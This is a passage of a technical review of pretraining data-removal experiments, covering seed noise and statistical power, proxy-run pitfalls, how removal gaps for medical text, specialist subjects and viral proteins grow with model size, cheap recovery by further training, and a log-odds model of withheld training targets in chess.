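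Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, tested their attribution method by removing the 20 to 100 passages that seemed most responsible for a sentence, retraining, and reporting how far the loss on that sentence rose above the original model's. But the original model had generated the sentence, so its loss was probably lower than a second model's would have been, even with the same training data. Part of the rise may therefore be unrelated to the missing passages. This affects their comparison between attribution methods less, because every method has the same baseline.

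The remedy is to retrain the full-data arm with the same new seeds as the filtered arm, and to choose the questions either without a model or with one that is not used again in the experiment.

### How many seeds to run

Fixing only the starting parameters, or only the order of the documents, barely reduces seed noise. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Each figure comes from five runs, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

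Some developers make training deterministic, so that the same run always gives the same model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how this helps trace sudden jumps in the loss to bad batches of data. Determinism does not remove the noise from a removal experiment, because the two datasets differ and even a tiny difference grows during training. Speck and Shepard compared runs that were bit-for-bit identical until the one row they changed. By the end, the models' parameters were 44% as far apart as those of two models with different seeds.

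The number of seeds determines how small an effect the experiment can find. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score between seeds and n the number of seeds in each arm. The average of one arm then has a standard deviation of σ/√n, and the difference between two averages has one of σ√(2/n). The usual convention is to ask for an 80% chance of finding a real difference with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. For this, the real difference must be about 2.8 times as large as its standard deviation, 1.96 to reach the threshold of the test and 0.84 to clear it four times out of five:

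smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 σ √(2/n)

The highest σ that Magnusson and colleagues found at 1 billion parameters was 2 percentage points. At that σ, the smallest detectable difference with three seeds per arm is 2.8 × 2 × √(2/3), or about 4.6 points. With twelve seeds per arm it is 2.3 points, so halving the smallest detectable difference takes four times as many runs.

The approximation understates the required difference when n is small, because it treats σ as known. In practice, researchers have to estimate σ from the same few runs, so the proper calculation uses the t distribution.

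| Seeds per arm | Approximation, σ = 2 points | With σ estimated from the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 6 | 3.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 12 | 2.3 points | 2.4 points |

Nadkarni and colleagues used two search methods to find documents relevant to MMLU questions, then replaced what each method found in the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell by 13.8 points with one method and by 3.8 with the other. Each comparison used three runs per arm, and the standard deviation in the second was about 2 points. The first drop is clear, but the second is smaller than three runs per arm can reliably detect. Even if the second comparison had shown no drop, the real loss could have been several points. A report of no effect should therefore give the smallest difference that the experiment could have reliably detected.

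Many pretraining studies have only one run per condition because of the cost. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models on artificial sequences before ordinary text, and repeated one of its 3-billion-parameter comparisons with three seeds. The models got better at reproducing earlier text word for word in two seeds and slightly worse in the third. The average gain was about as large as the ordinary variation between checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different points in training.

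Estimating σ takes less compute if only the end of a run is repeated. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports three versions of a 1.6-billion-parameter model that shared the first 90% of their training and finished on different text. Their average score over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but single tests varied more, with scores from 63.1% to 64.8% on one test of commonsense questions. Both figures are probably too low for a removal experiment, because its runs are trained separately from the start and its result usually depends on one narrow test.

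### Getting more from each run

Researchers can use the same seeds in each arm and compare the runs in pairs. If paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the smallest detectable difference becomes 2.8σ√(2(1−ρ)/n), so a correlation of 0.5 would save half the runs. For Speck and Shepard's main measure, the correlation was close to zero, so pairing saved almost no runs. They recommend spending the money on more passages instead of more seeds, since an extra passage costs the same and shows whether a result holds for other text. The same advice suits removal experiments, because running 20 seeds on one removal set doesn't show whether the result holds for another set.

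One run can also serve several experiments. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) carried out ten at once by changing 1.8% of the 210 billion tokens used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The experiments tested knowledge of invented facts, mathematical reasoning and memorization, among other things, and reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies that had used separate runs. On 10,000 unrelated questions, the altered model scored 55.2% and the unaltered one 55.5%.

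In a removal study, each run could leave out a random half of ten removal sets. With 24 such runs, every set would be missing from about 12 and present in about 12. Testing the sets one at a time with 12 seeds each would take 132 runs, including 12 on the full data. The smaller number of runs is enough only if the sets don't affect each other's results. Bordt and Pawelczyk check for such interference beforehand by briefly training a saved model on the data for one experiment and measuring the outcomes of all the others. They detected none among their ten experiments but did find it among ordinary benchmarks, where training on the answers to an easy set of science questions raised the score on a harder set by 6.2 points. Removal sets on related subjects, or ones that take out a large share of the data, therefore still need separate runs.

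### Fixing the score beforehand

A language model can be scored in hundreds of ways. If researchers compare two arms on 20 unrelated scores, testing each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows a false difference. They should therefore write down the main score, the comparison and the rule for handling multiple tests before training starts. They should also write down the learning rate or rates in advance, since these can change which dataset looks better.

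Speck and Shepard did most of this, and their results also show how much the choice of score matters. Their registered measure was the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises partway along a straight line between the parameters of two models. This general measure of how differently two models work did not distinguish the passage about a real person from the one about an invented person. Speck and Shepard detected an effect of the passages only when they measured the loss on the passages themselves, in a test they added later and label exploratory. A removal experiment should likewise use a direct test of the removed material as its main score, with general loss as a check for wider damage.

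### Runs that stop early

With three arms and 12 seeds, even a modest experiment takes 36 full training runs, so shorter runs are attractive. Each short run should have its own complete learning-rate schedule. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which improves the model noticeably, and stopping a full run early skips this step. Bordt and Pawelczyk, for example, followed the original OLMo 2 schedule for 90,000 steps and then lowered the learning rate to zero over another 10,000.

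A short run still tends to understate the removal gap for capabilities that models learn late. If neither arm has acquired the capability yet, the gap is zero, as it is when the proxy is too small. A short run probably also understates the filtered model's final score, because longer training gives the model more time to learn the capability from the remaining documents. A developer who uses a short run to show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge would therefore tend to underestimate what the fully trained model knows.

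The kinds of text that matter may also change during training. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, examined 18 training runs of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They estimated how far each sampled piece of text moved the parameters towards their final values. Early in training, literary text contributed more to this movement than text on science and technology, but later the order reversed. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution was largest after about 40,000 of 143,000 steps. If removal gaps follow the same pattern, an experiment that stops early would underestimate the effect of removing scientific documents and overestimate the effect of removing literary ones.

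That is a big assumption, because the study measures how far the parameters move, not what the models can do. In Speck and Shepard's experiments, the distance between the altered and unaltered models was 44% of the distance between models trained from different seeds, but the loss barrier was only 3% as high. Large movements can therefore leave a model's behaviour almost unchanged. The reversal between literature and science is a reason to repeat a removal experiment at two or three training lengths, but it can't be used to correct results from short runs.

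### Continuing from a checkpoint

Another way to save compute is to start from a checkpoint and train for a while with and without the documents. Nadkarni and colleagues did this with OLMo 2 models, training the 1-billion-parameter model for 500 steps and the 7-billion-parameter model for 150. For facts that the model learned during those steps, such as that Paris is the capital of France, they replaced every document from those steps that mentioned both names. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. The models failed to learn the facts at all only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was between 17% and 44% of the documents.

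A natural explanation is that the model had already learned part of each fact from earlier batches, which the researchers did not change. They mention this possibility, and also that their search may have missed relevant documents. A run continued from a checkpoint shows only what the documents add after that point, so it understates the gap that would result from never training on them. This error is likely to be larger for later checkpoints.

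The opposite error occurs when the documents in question are the last ones the model saw. Speck and Shepard inserted their 194-token passages at step 200 of 9,536. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a passage predicted it better than models that had seen the other one, by 0.039 nats for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one. The direction was the same in all eight seeds. By the end of training, the differences were about 0.01 nats, in opposite directions, and indistinguishable from zero. For the passage about the invented person, the experiment could have detected a difference of 0.025 nats, so it would have detected an effect of the original size. For the passage about the real person, the limit was 0.079 nats, so the experiment could have missed an effect that had not shrunk at all.

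The result concerns one exposure, early in training, in one small model. Repetition makes an effect last longer. Bordt and Pawelczyk scattered the answers to benchmark questions through their training data and compared the finished model's accuracy on these questions with its accuracy on similar ones. The advantage was about one point for answers that appeared four times and 19 points for answers that appeared 144 times. A short run is therefore most likely to show a gap that a full run would erase when the removal set has only a few documents per fact.

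To see whether a gap lasts, researchers can continue training both arms on the same ordinary text, still without the withheld documents, and test them at intervals. (Giving the documents back to a trained model is a different experiment, which is useful for forecasting.) Testing after only a few steps is particularly risky. In Speck and Shepard's runs, the difference in training loss between altered and unaltered models almost vanished ten steps after the change, then grew more than 100-fold over the next 100 steps.

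### Testing data in the final phase

Developers often finish pretraining with a phase in which they lower the learning rate and add more high-quality text. Because this phase is short, it has become a standard way to test data. For *Olmo 3* (2025), developers trained on a candidate source for 5 to 10 billion tokens and compared the result with a run of the same length on web text alone, then combined promising sources in runs of 100 billion tokens. The Beam developers use smaller models and fill half of each test run with the new source and half with a mixture from their previous large run.

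In *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025) show that a test at a single run length can pick the wrong source. They continued training a 7-billion-parameter model for between 2 and 75 billion tokens, with 10% of the text from the source under test, and compared each run with one of the same length without that source. On medical questions, web text rephrased by another model did better than carefully filtered web text in short runs and worse in longer ones. They suspect that the rephrased text was too repetitive to keep helping. Most of their runs used a single seed, so it is uncertain exactly where the order changed.

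Final-phase tests measure the benefit of adding documents to a model that has nearly finished training, which is not the same as the loss from removing them. If the model has already learned most of what the documents contain, adding more of them helps little, even if it would perform far worse on the subject without any such documents in its pretraining data. The test then understates how much the model depends on them. For a rare subject, the test can overstate this dependence, because the documents make up a much larger share of the text than they normally would, and no later training follows that could weaken what the model learned from them.

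Adding text in a test's format can also raise a model's score without adding knowledge. When Ostapenko and colleagues attached multiple-choice questions to Wikipedia articles that had nothing to do with medicine, the model's score on medical multiple-choice questions rose a lot. The score did not visibly change when they graded the same questions by the probability of each answer as a continuation of the text. Removing a set full of exam questions could likewise lower multiple-choice scores a lot with hardly any loss of knowledge, so researchers should score the models in both ways.

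## How the effect of removal has changed with model size so far

Few researchers have repeated the same removal at several model sizes, which is necessary to measure how its effect changes with size. The three main series of experiments removed medical text, specialist technical subjects and viral proteins. In all three, the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the removed material as size increased. There is less evidence on what the models can do with that material, and findings conflict on whether larger models regain it more easily.

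### Medical text and the compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained their medical models at six sizes. They used web pages selected for educational value, because even their largest models did poorly on medical questions after training on ordinary web text.

They removed the medical material in two ways. In document removal, they dropped every page that a classifier rated as medical, about 18% of all pages. In token removal, a classifier rated each token in context, and they replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict them. Token removal is much more thorough, because about 77% of the pages contained some medical tokens, and document removal leaves the medical phrases scattered through pages on other subjects. Document removal also discards a lot of non-medical text, since only about half of the tokens on the removed pages were medical.

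The compute slowdown that Rathi and Radford report is a ratio:

compute slowdown = C_filtered / C_matched

Here C_filtered is the compute used to train the filtered model, and C_matched is the compute with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on medical text. C_matched is read from a plot of the unfiltered models' losses against their training compute, with logarithmic scales on both axes and straight lines joining the points. It is the compute at which the line reaches the filtered model's loss.

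Suppose that unfiltered models reach a medical loss of 3.20 nats with 10¹⁸ training operations, 2.80 with 10¹⁹ and 2.45 with 10²⁰, while a filtered model trained with 10²⁰ operations has a loss of 3.00. The removal gap at 10²⁰ operations is 0.55 nats. An unfiltered model would reach a loss of 3.00 with about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the slowdown is about 33-fold.

The slowdown can grow even when the gap in nats stays the same. If a filtered model trained with 10¹⁹ operations were also 0.55 nats worse than its unfiltered counterpart, its loss would be 3.35 and its slowdown only about 22-fold. Loss falls slowly with compute, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large factor of compute, and that factor grows as the loss gets lower. A report of a growing slowdown should therefore also give the losses.

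In this case, the losses support the trend. The filtered models' loss on medical text fell more slowly with compute, and the slowdown grew with model size for both document and token removal. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was around 30-fold for document removal and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. These slowdowns correspond to unfiltered models of about 330 million and 22 million parameters, respectively, at the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

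The second of these sizes is well below the 61 million parameters of the smallest model in the series. The largest of the six models used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so the 7,000-fold figure must depend on extending the unfiltered line below the smallest model or on a smaller model outside the stated range. The figure is good evidence of a very large effect but not a precise measurement.

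Loss also tends to exaggerate the effect of filtering individual tokens. Rathi and Radford point out that this filtering affects the loss directly, because the model is not trained to predict the tokens it is then tested on. They therefore also tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on questions. The model trained with token removal answered free-form medical questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document removal had a milder effect. The 30-fold figure is the relevant one for an experiment that removes whole documents.

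The question-answering results cover only one model size because the smaller models were too weak for such tests. The evidence for a trend therefore comes entirely from the loss on medical text.

### The gap on medical exam questions

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a similar series of models at four sizes from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They mainly studied a way to actively suppress knowledge during pretraining, but they trained ordinary filtered models for comparison. They scored the models by loss on the correct answers to medical questions.

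With document removal, the gap on these answers did not widen. It was 1.39 at the smallest model size, then 1.24, 1.37 and 1.27 at successively larger sizes. With token removal, it rose from 2.39 at 113 million parameters to 2.61 at 521 million. It reached 3.04 at the largest size, but the researchers also used a stricter filter there, raising the share of tokens removed from 15% to 20%.

These results don't contradict the trend in the compute slowdown, since a constant gap in loss can mean a growing slowdown. The models also span only a ninefold range of sizes, and noise between seeds could hide a small trend. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a gap which widens on medical articles also widens on medical questions. Much of the loss on an article comes from its vocabulary and style, and a larger unfiltered model may get better at predicting those without getting much better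 at choosing treatments.

### Specialist subjects in models of up to 5 billion parameters

The series with the largest language models comes from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They designed a network in which each sensitive subject has its own module that a developer can switch off, and compared it with ordinary filtering at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The training data consisted of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers, plus text on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in the programming language Lisp, each making up about 0.25% of the total. The filtered models' training data included the virology papers but not the other three subjects.

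As model size increased, the filtered models stayed level with the unfiltered ones on general text and virology but fell further behind on the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues ran three seeds at each size up to 800 million parameters but only one each at 2 billion and 5 billion, so the trend is less certain at those two sizes.

Roland and colleagues also convert losses into compute, but they compare a filtered model with earlier stages of an unfiltered model of the same size, whereas Rathi and Radford compare it with smaller unfiltered models that have finished training. Roland and colleagues measure the unfiltered model's loss about 100 times during training, fit a curve and find the step s at which the curve reaches the filtered model's final loss. The compute ratio is s divided by the total number of steps. A ratio of 0.5 means that the unfiltered model reached that loss halfway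 through its training, so filtering caused a twofold slowdown.

By this measure the effects look far smaller. At 200 million parameters, the modular network, whose results closely track those of filtering, had a ratio of about 0.7 on removed subjects, or a slowdown of only 1.4-fold. One reason is that the unfiltered models had seen little text on these subjects, so there was less to lose. The method of comparison probably also makes the effect look smaller, because the filtered model benefited from the falling learning rate at the end of training, while most earlier checkpoints of the unfiltered model did not. The unfiltered model therefore needs more steps to match it. Slowdowns from the two studies should not be plotted on the same chart.

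### Viral proteins

The most detailed figures on how the gap grows come from protein language models. These models treat a protein, which is a chain of amino acids, as text in an alphabet of about 20 letters, and they learn by predicting hidden letters from the ones on either side. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

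The basic filter removed all viral proteins, 0.9% of the sequences. A wider filter also removed proteins from other organisms that closely resemble viral ones, for a total of 4.8%. The researchers measured the loss on about 5,000 viral proteins that no model had trained on. They also tested a practical ability, ranking mutations by their effect on a protein. The score is the rank correlation between a model's ranking and laboratory measurements, averaged over 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins.

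| Parameters | Rise in loss without viral proteins | Further rise without similar proteins | Change in rank correlation without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 nats | 0.0005 nats | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 nats | 0.0007 nats | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 nats | 0.012 nats | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 nats | 0.036 nats | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 nats | 0.086 nats | −0.124 |

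(The caption under the original figures says that positive differences in loss favour the filtered model. The text and charts show that the opposite is true.)

The gap in loss widens with each increase in model size. The gap in the ability to rank mutations is close to zero in the two smallest models and becomes clear only at 650 million parameters and above. Someone using the 35-million-parameter model as a proxy would have concluded that removing viral proteins does not affect this ability. On proteins from other organisms, the loss changed by at most 0.008 nats at any size, so the filter did not damage the models in general.

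Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once. Their significance tests show that the differences between two particular models hold across many proteins, but not that a second pair of models would give the same result. The regularity of the trend partly makes up for this. If the true gap in loss were the same at all five sizes and the measured gaps varied only because of seed noise, they would increase steadily with model size once in 120 times.

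A more serious limit is that a single family of viruses accounts for most of the effect. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it contributed about 78% of the total rise in loss across the families with enough test proteins to measure. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any decline on the laboratory measurements. The widening average therefore largely reflects one group of proteins, and reporting only a removal experiment's average would hide this.

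### Why the gap widens

In all three series, the filtered models improve with size on the removed material, but more slowly than the unfiltered models. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered protein models gained 0.196 in rank correlation on viral proteins. The models trained without viral proteins gained 0.071, or 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On proteins from other organisms, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

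Roland and colleagues suggest an explanation. Much of what a small model learns about any subject is general, such as grammar and common words, and it can learn this just as well from other text, so filtering has little effect on it. Once a larger model has learned these general patterns, more of its further improvement has to come from the subject's own documents, which filtering removes. If the losses of filtered and unfiltered models each follow their own power law, this difference in the rate of improvement is enough to produce a widening gap.

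The protein results fit this account. Filtering raised the loss most for the virus families that the unfiltered models predicted best, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 across families. Where the unfiltered model had learned little about a family beyond general patterns, there was little for filtering to remove. To avoid a spurious correlation, Maiwald and colleagues measured the unfiltered model's performance on one half of each family's test proteins and the damage from filtering on the other half.

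In Mohri's experiments, the removal gap for poor-quality text also rises with model size, but it is negative for small models because they have no spare capacity for such text. Any model that can learn from medical articles or viral proteins benefits from them, so there is no reason to expect their removal gap to be negative at small sizes.

### What "larger" means in each series

The series differ in whether their larger models have more parameters, more training text or both. The figures below for the medical models assume 20 training tokens per parameter.

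| Removed material | Parameters | Training tokens | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text | 61 million to 1.8 billion | 1.2 billion to 36 billion | about 900-fold |
| Cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | 50 million to 5 billion | 1 billion to 100 billion | about 10,000-fold |
| Viral proteins | 8 million to 3 billion | 315 billion at every size | about 375-fold |

In the two language series, larger models train on more text, and the experiments remove the same share of it at every size, so the removal set grows too. The unfiltered 50-million-parameter model trained on about 2.4 million tokens from each specialist subject, and the 5-billion-parameter model trained on about 250 million. Part of the widening gap may therefore come from removing about a hundred times as much relevant text.

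In the protein series, models of every size trained on the same proteins for the same number of steps. The gap still widened with size, so size alone is enough to widen it. Too little training can't explain why the smallest model had almost no gap, because it trained on about 39,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 105 for the largest. This agrees with experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which small models failed to learn rare tasks however long they trained.

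Longer training widens the gap in models that are large enough. Maiwald and colleagues tested their 650-million-parameter models every 25,000 steps. The wider filter raised loss on viral proteins by 0.058 nats at the first test and by 0.147 at the last, after 150,000 steps. Over the last 50,000 steps, the unfiltered model's loss fell by 0.037 nats and the filtered model's by only 0.010. The original models of this design trained for 500,000 steps, so the gaps in the table are probably smaller than full training would have produced, especially for the largest model.

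A frontier model may match neither design, because its additional training text may include few new documents on the subject. The removal set would then stay about the same size while the model and the rest of the data grow. None of the three series tests this case. Researchers could test it with little compute by keeping the removal set fixed and adding only unrelated text as they enlarge the proxy model.

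### How cheaply the lost ability returns

Training a filtered model on the removed material shows how much training it takes to make up for the removal. This matters for developers who publish a model's parameters, because anyone can then train the model further. All four studies ran this test, and their results seem to conflict on the effect of model size.

Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models on medical articles until they matched the unfiltered models' loss on such articles. Larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to reach that point. Filtering was still harder to undo than unlearning, in which developers try to erase knowledge from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many training tokens as undoing the unlearning method they tested, and undoing document removal took 1.5 times as many.

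Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in their protein models, where the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grew with model size. They had expected larger models to recover with fewer tokens. Larger models improved faster with each step of further training, but they had a wider gap to close, which more than offset their faster improvement.

Most of the disagreement disappears when both shares are calculated on the same basis. The protein models all had the same amount of pretraining, so the share rises whenever the number of tokens needed for recovery rises. In the medical series, pretraining grew in proportion to model size, so the share falls unless the number of tokens needed grows at least as fast. The table below shows the protein models' recovery on both bases, for the wider filter and a group of viral proteins that was slow to recover. The last column divides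 the recovery tokens by the number of pretraining tokens a model of that size would have had at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Share of actual pretraining tokens | Share at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.08–0.13% | 9–13% |
| 650 million | 0.29–0.33% | 7–8% |
| 3 billion | 0.25–0.42% | 1.3–2.2% |

On the second basis, the share falls with size, as Rathi and Radford found. The conversion is rough, because shorter pretraining would also have left a smaller gap to close. The rise on the first basis is uncertain for the largest model, which Maiwald and colleagues tested at only four points during recovery. Its interval in the table is therefore wide and includes the whole of the 650-million-parameter model's interval. They tested the largest model more often on ranking mutations, and on that measure the number of tokens needed continued to rise.

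Glarou and Jaggi's figures help to settle the matter for medical text because they give the number of recovery tokens directly. After document removal, recovery took about 130,000 tokens at 113 million parameters and 100,000 at 1.03 billion. That number hardly changed while pretraining grew ninefold, so recovery tokens fell from about 0.006% of pretraining tokens to 0.0005%. After token removal, the number rose from 160,000 to 230,000, partly because the filter was stricter at the largest size, but the share still fell. The protein models still differ, because the number of recovery tokens they required grew severalfold between the smallest and largest sizes.

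To recover, the models had to match the unfiltered model's loss on research articles, and they could probably do much of this by adapting to the articles' vocabulary and format. A recovery test that uses only loss is therefore weak evidence of how much knowledge has returned, and it does not show that 100,000 tokens can teach a model medicine. That is about the length of a short book, while the removed text ran to billions of tokens at the largest model size.

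Further training on the removed protein families also restored the ability to rank mutations, and the recovered 3-billion-parameter model then did as well as the unfiltered one when both were trained on laboratory measurements. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that even the most expensive recovery would cost less than 80 dollars in computing time. Without any viral data, training the filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap on viral ones, though the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

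Roland and colleagues instead gave every filtered model the same sample of about half a million tokens on each removed subject and measured how far it recovered. Larger models recovered less. But half a million tokens is over a fifth of what the smallest unfiltered model had seen on a subject and only 0.2% of what the largest had. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the trend expected. The test can't show whether the amount of text needed for a full recovery grows faster or slower than pretraining does as models get larger.

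### Whether the trend could reverse

Rathi and Radford warn that the effect of filtering could stop growing and begin to shrink in models larger than theirs. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter missed, or from examples a user or search tool supplies after training. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters, larger than any in these series. The 5-billion-parameter language models took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, less than a hundred-thousandth of the number used in the largest known training run.

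None of the three series shows a reversal yet, but the protein models show signs of the mechanism that could cause one. Removing the non-viral relatives of viral proteins, as well as the viral proteins themselves, made no measurable difference at 8 million parameters, but at 3 billion it increased the rise in loss by half. The larger model had evidently learned about viral proteins from these relatives, which the basic filter left in and the smallest model could not use. A researcher who compared the two filters only on the smallest model would have had no reason to choose the wider one.

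Filtering errors also weaken the effect of removal. When Rathi and Radford trained their token classifier on coarser labels, the filter was only slightly less effective overall, but its effect grew more slowly with model size. Roland and colleagues tested a much cruder failure at 400 million parameters. They hid the subject labels of half the training data, so the filter missed half of what it should have removed. The filtered model matched the loss that the unfiltered model reached after 85% of its training, so little of the effect was left.

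Researchers can check whether a reversal is approaching by training two models at each size, one with a strict filter and one with a loose filter. If the difference between the two models grows with size, the larger models are making more use of what the loose filter leaves in, and the gap measured with that filter will probably stop widening sooner. The strict filter will also have missed something, so the gap measured with it could eventually stop widening too, at a size nobody has tested.

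## Predicting the loss in a larger model from a series of small ones

The removal gaps measured so far mostly widen with model size, but predicting the gap in a larger model also requires a rule for how fast they widen, and evidence that the rule works on models that weren't used to choose it. Marosi and Antal have tested such a rule in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They trained models on chess and Othello games, molecules written as text, nested brackets and web pages, and withheld the training signal for single skills, such as getting out of check.

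### Withholding targets and keeping the text

Each token in a training text serves as context for the tokens after it and as a target for the model to predict. Marosi and Antal remove only the second use. They mark every token that exercises a skill, keep a fraction f of these tokens as targets, and leave the rest out of the training loss. With f = 0.1, a chess model still reads every reply to a check but is trained to predict only a tenth of them.

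Thinning targets this way is a cleaner experiment than deleting documents. Every model trains on the same text, so the researchers don't need to find replacement text, and they know exactly what share they withheld. Dropping the same number of targets at random did not delay the skill. Giving every target a tenth of its usual weight had the same effect as keeping a tenth of the targets, to within about 0.01 logits.

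Developers delete documents, though, so it matters whether deletion and thinning give similar results. When the researchers discarded whole games that contained a check until the same share of replies was left, the delay was 78–87% as long as with thinning.

The king safety score is the probability the model gives to legal replies, divided by the total probability it gives to legal replies and to moves that leave the king in danger. Most results are changes in the log odds of this score.

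### Comparing models at equal background loss

Larger models are better at nearly everything. To separate the effect of withholding data from this general improvement, Marosi and Antal compare models at equal background loss, whatever their size.

This works only if models with the same background loss are about equally skilled when nothing is withheld. To check this, the researchers fitted curves of skill against background loss for 21 skills, mostly on smaller models, and tested them on 98 other runs. The typical error was 0.031 logits, and no run with 100 million or more parameters had a typical error above 0.16.

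*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) reports a similar result from over 6,000 checkpoints. Models trained on the same data to the same loss did about equally well on other tests, and model size, context length and optimizer settings had little effect. Changing the training data moved the whole curve relating loss to test performance, and even removing duplicates shifted it slightly. A removal experiment changes the data, so a filtered model's background loss provides only a common scale for measuring how far the removed skill's curve has moved. It can't show how much of that skill the model has.

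The horizontal movement, or delay, is how much further background loss has to fall before the thinned model reaches a given score. In chess models from 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters, keeping 10% of the targets delayed scores of 0.70 and above by 0.29 to 0.49 nats. The delay changed by at most 0.03 nats for each tenfold increase in size, which is encouraging for extrapolation. The vertical movement, the drop in log odds at a given background loss, does change as models improve, but it follows a simple formula.

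### Deriving the shift in log odds

Take one chess position in which the king is in check. The derivation assumes that the model treats certain training positions as equivalent to this one, and gives each move a probability equal to its weighted share of the targets at those positions. Some of these targets are replies to check, which count with weight f. The others come from the rest of the training data and have a total weight of τ, on a scale where the replies to check would have a weight of 1 if none were withheld. The probability of move m is then

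p(m) = (f · π_S(m) + τ · π_R(m)) / (f + τ)

where π_S(m) is the move's share among the replies to check and π_R(m) its share among the other targets.

The replies to check never leave the king in danger, so only the rest of the data gives any probability to unsafe moves. Let ℓ_S and ℓ_R be the shares of legal moves in the two groups, and u_R the share of unsafe moves in the second. The odds of a legal reply are

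odds(f) = (f · ℓ_S + τ · ℓ_R) / (τ · u_R)

These odds rise in a straight line as f increases. The last step is to divide odds(f) by odds(1), the odds with every target kept, and to count only the legal moves that the rest of the data contributes, which multiplies τ by ℓ_R/ℓ_S. The logarithm of the result is

shift in log odds = ln((f + τ) / (1 + τ))

and this rescaled τ is the corpus support.

Suppose the training targets are votes. The replies to check contribute 100 votes, all for legal moves, and the rest of the data contributes 10 for legal moves and 40 for unsafe ones. With all the replies kept, the odds of a legal move are 110 to 40, or 2.75. With 30% kept they are 40 to 40, or 1, and with none they are 10 to 40, or 0.25. Corpus support is 10/100, or 0.1. For f = 0.3 the formula gives ln(0.4/1.1), or −1.01, which is the log of the ratio of the new odds to the original odds, 1/2.75.

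When f = 0, the formula becomes ln(τ/(1 + τ)). Researchers can therefore calculate τ from two models with the same background loss, one trained with all of the skill's targets and one with none. They can then use the formula to calculate the shift for every fraction in between, without any fitting.

### Why the gap widens

In the chess models, τ fell from about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 nats to about 0.015 at 1.85 nats. The formula gives these shifts, in logits:

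| Share of targets kept | τ = 0.15 | τ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −1.85 | −3.12 |
| None | −2.04 | −4.21 |

With every target withheld, the odds of a legal reply are 13% of the full model's at the earlier stage and 1.5% at the later one. The withheld model still improved over this range, but less than the full model did. Taken over all test positions together, its odds of a legal reply grew 1.5-fold, while the full model's grew fivefold. Corpus support is measured relative to what the skill's own targets add, so it falls when those targets become more useful, even if the model also learns more from the rest of the data. This fits the explanation that Roland and colleagues gave for widening gaps, and it would also produce the trend that Rathi and Radford saw in medical text.

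Part of the support comes from closely related material. When Marosi and Antal also withheld targets on boards where the king was not in check but a careless move would expose the king, τ fell by 63%. Withholding random groups of positions lowered τ by 33% or 19%, roughly in line with the size of each group.

The formula also implies that a filter's mistakes matter more as models improve. At τ = 0.15, a model that keeps 3% of the targets is only about 0.2 logits better than one that keeps none, but at τ = 0.015 it is 1.1 logits better. As τ falls, the shift with 3% kept can never go beyond ln 0.03, or −3.51, whereas the shift with nothing kept has no limit. This is another reason to expect a gap measured with a leaky filter to stop widening eventually, and small models would show little sign of this because their τ is still high. Rathi and Radford found a pattern consistent with this when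 they added errors to their token classifier. A slight increase in a low error rate made filtering much less effective, while further errors did little extra harm.

Each of these shifts applies to a single position, but a test score combines many. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on one question and 10% on another, for an average of 50%. Lowering both by one logit lowers the average to about 40%, a shift of only 0.39 logits. In chess, the shift in the combined score was between 0.55 and 0.67 times the shift at each position, so −4.21 at each position would become roughly −2.3 to −2.8 in the combined score. Two tests of the same skill can therefore show different gaps after the same removal because one has a wider spread of easy and hard questions.

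### Tests in chess

Marosi and Antal calculated τ from 9.7-million-parameter models that kept all or none of the targets, and used it to predict 15 models that kept between 5% and 70%. The root-mean-square error was 0.039 logits. They repeated the test with 64 million parameters and much smaller fractions:

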